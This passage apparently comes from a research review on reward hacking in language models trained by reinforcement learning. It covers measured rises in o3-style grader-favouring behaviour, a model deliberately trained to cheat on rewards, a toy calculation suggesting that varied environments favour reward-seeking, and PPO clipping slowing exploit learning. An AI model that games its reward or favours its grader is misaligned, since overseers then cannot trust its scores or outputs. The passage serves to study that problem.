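The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding style, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to rise during training, averaged over 14 evaluations. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so a general rise in obedience is an unlikely explanation. The trend varied between evaluations. The documents also lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises in both conditions, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its rewards raised its gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points, which supports the measure.

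*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. The project was small and Olmo 3 was trained differently, so this does not refute the o3 result, but the result may not apply to every model.

In the idealised updates described earlier, the share of responses with a given trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. A trait therefore spreads if responses that have it score above average, whether or not it causes the high scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a fuller account, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of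 computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 100,000 times less likely than a habit that works in only one environment, and each successful update raises a strategy's log-odds by 1. To catch up, reward-seeking has to gain about 11.5 more than the habit. If 20 updates are split evenly between two environments, reward-seeking gains 20 and each habit gains 10, so the habits remain more likely. If the 20 updates are split among five environments, each habit gains only 4, and reward-seeking becomes more likely than any of them. Adding environments is a common way to make training harder to exploit, so it would matter if doing so also favoured reward-seeking. Real strategies, however, do not gain at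 such even rates.

### A problem of PPO or of reinforcement learning?

Almost nothing in this argument depends on PPO. Best-of-n sampling and DPO also over-optimise, and neither uses a trust region. The heavy-tailed theorem concerns which policies exist within a given KL divergence, whatever algorithm finds them. The remedies also work with other optimisers, although Moskovitz and colleagues tested theirs with PPO. Højmark and colleagues describe what happened during a reinforcement learning run and do not identify clipping as a cause.

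PPO's clip does affect how quickly a policy can learn an exploit. If the clip limits the increase in a rare token's probability to 20% per batch, the probability takes about 47 batches to rise from 0.0001 to 0.5. DPPO's total variation limit of 0.2 would allow the same rise in three batches. The slower rise under PPO gives developers more checkpoints at which to notice the exploit, provided they measure quality with something other than the exploited reward.
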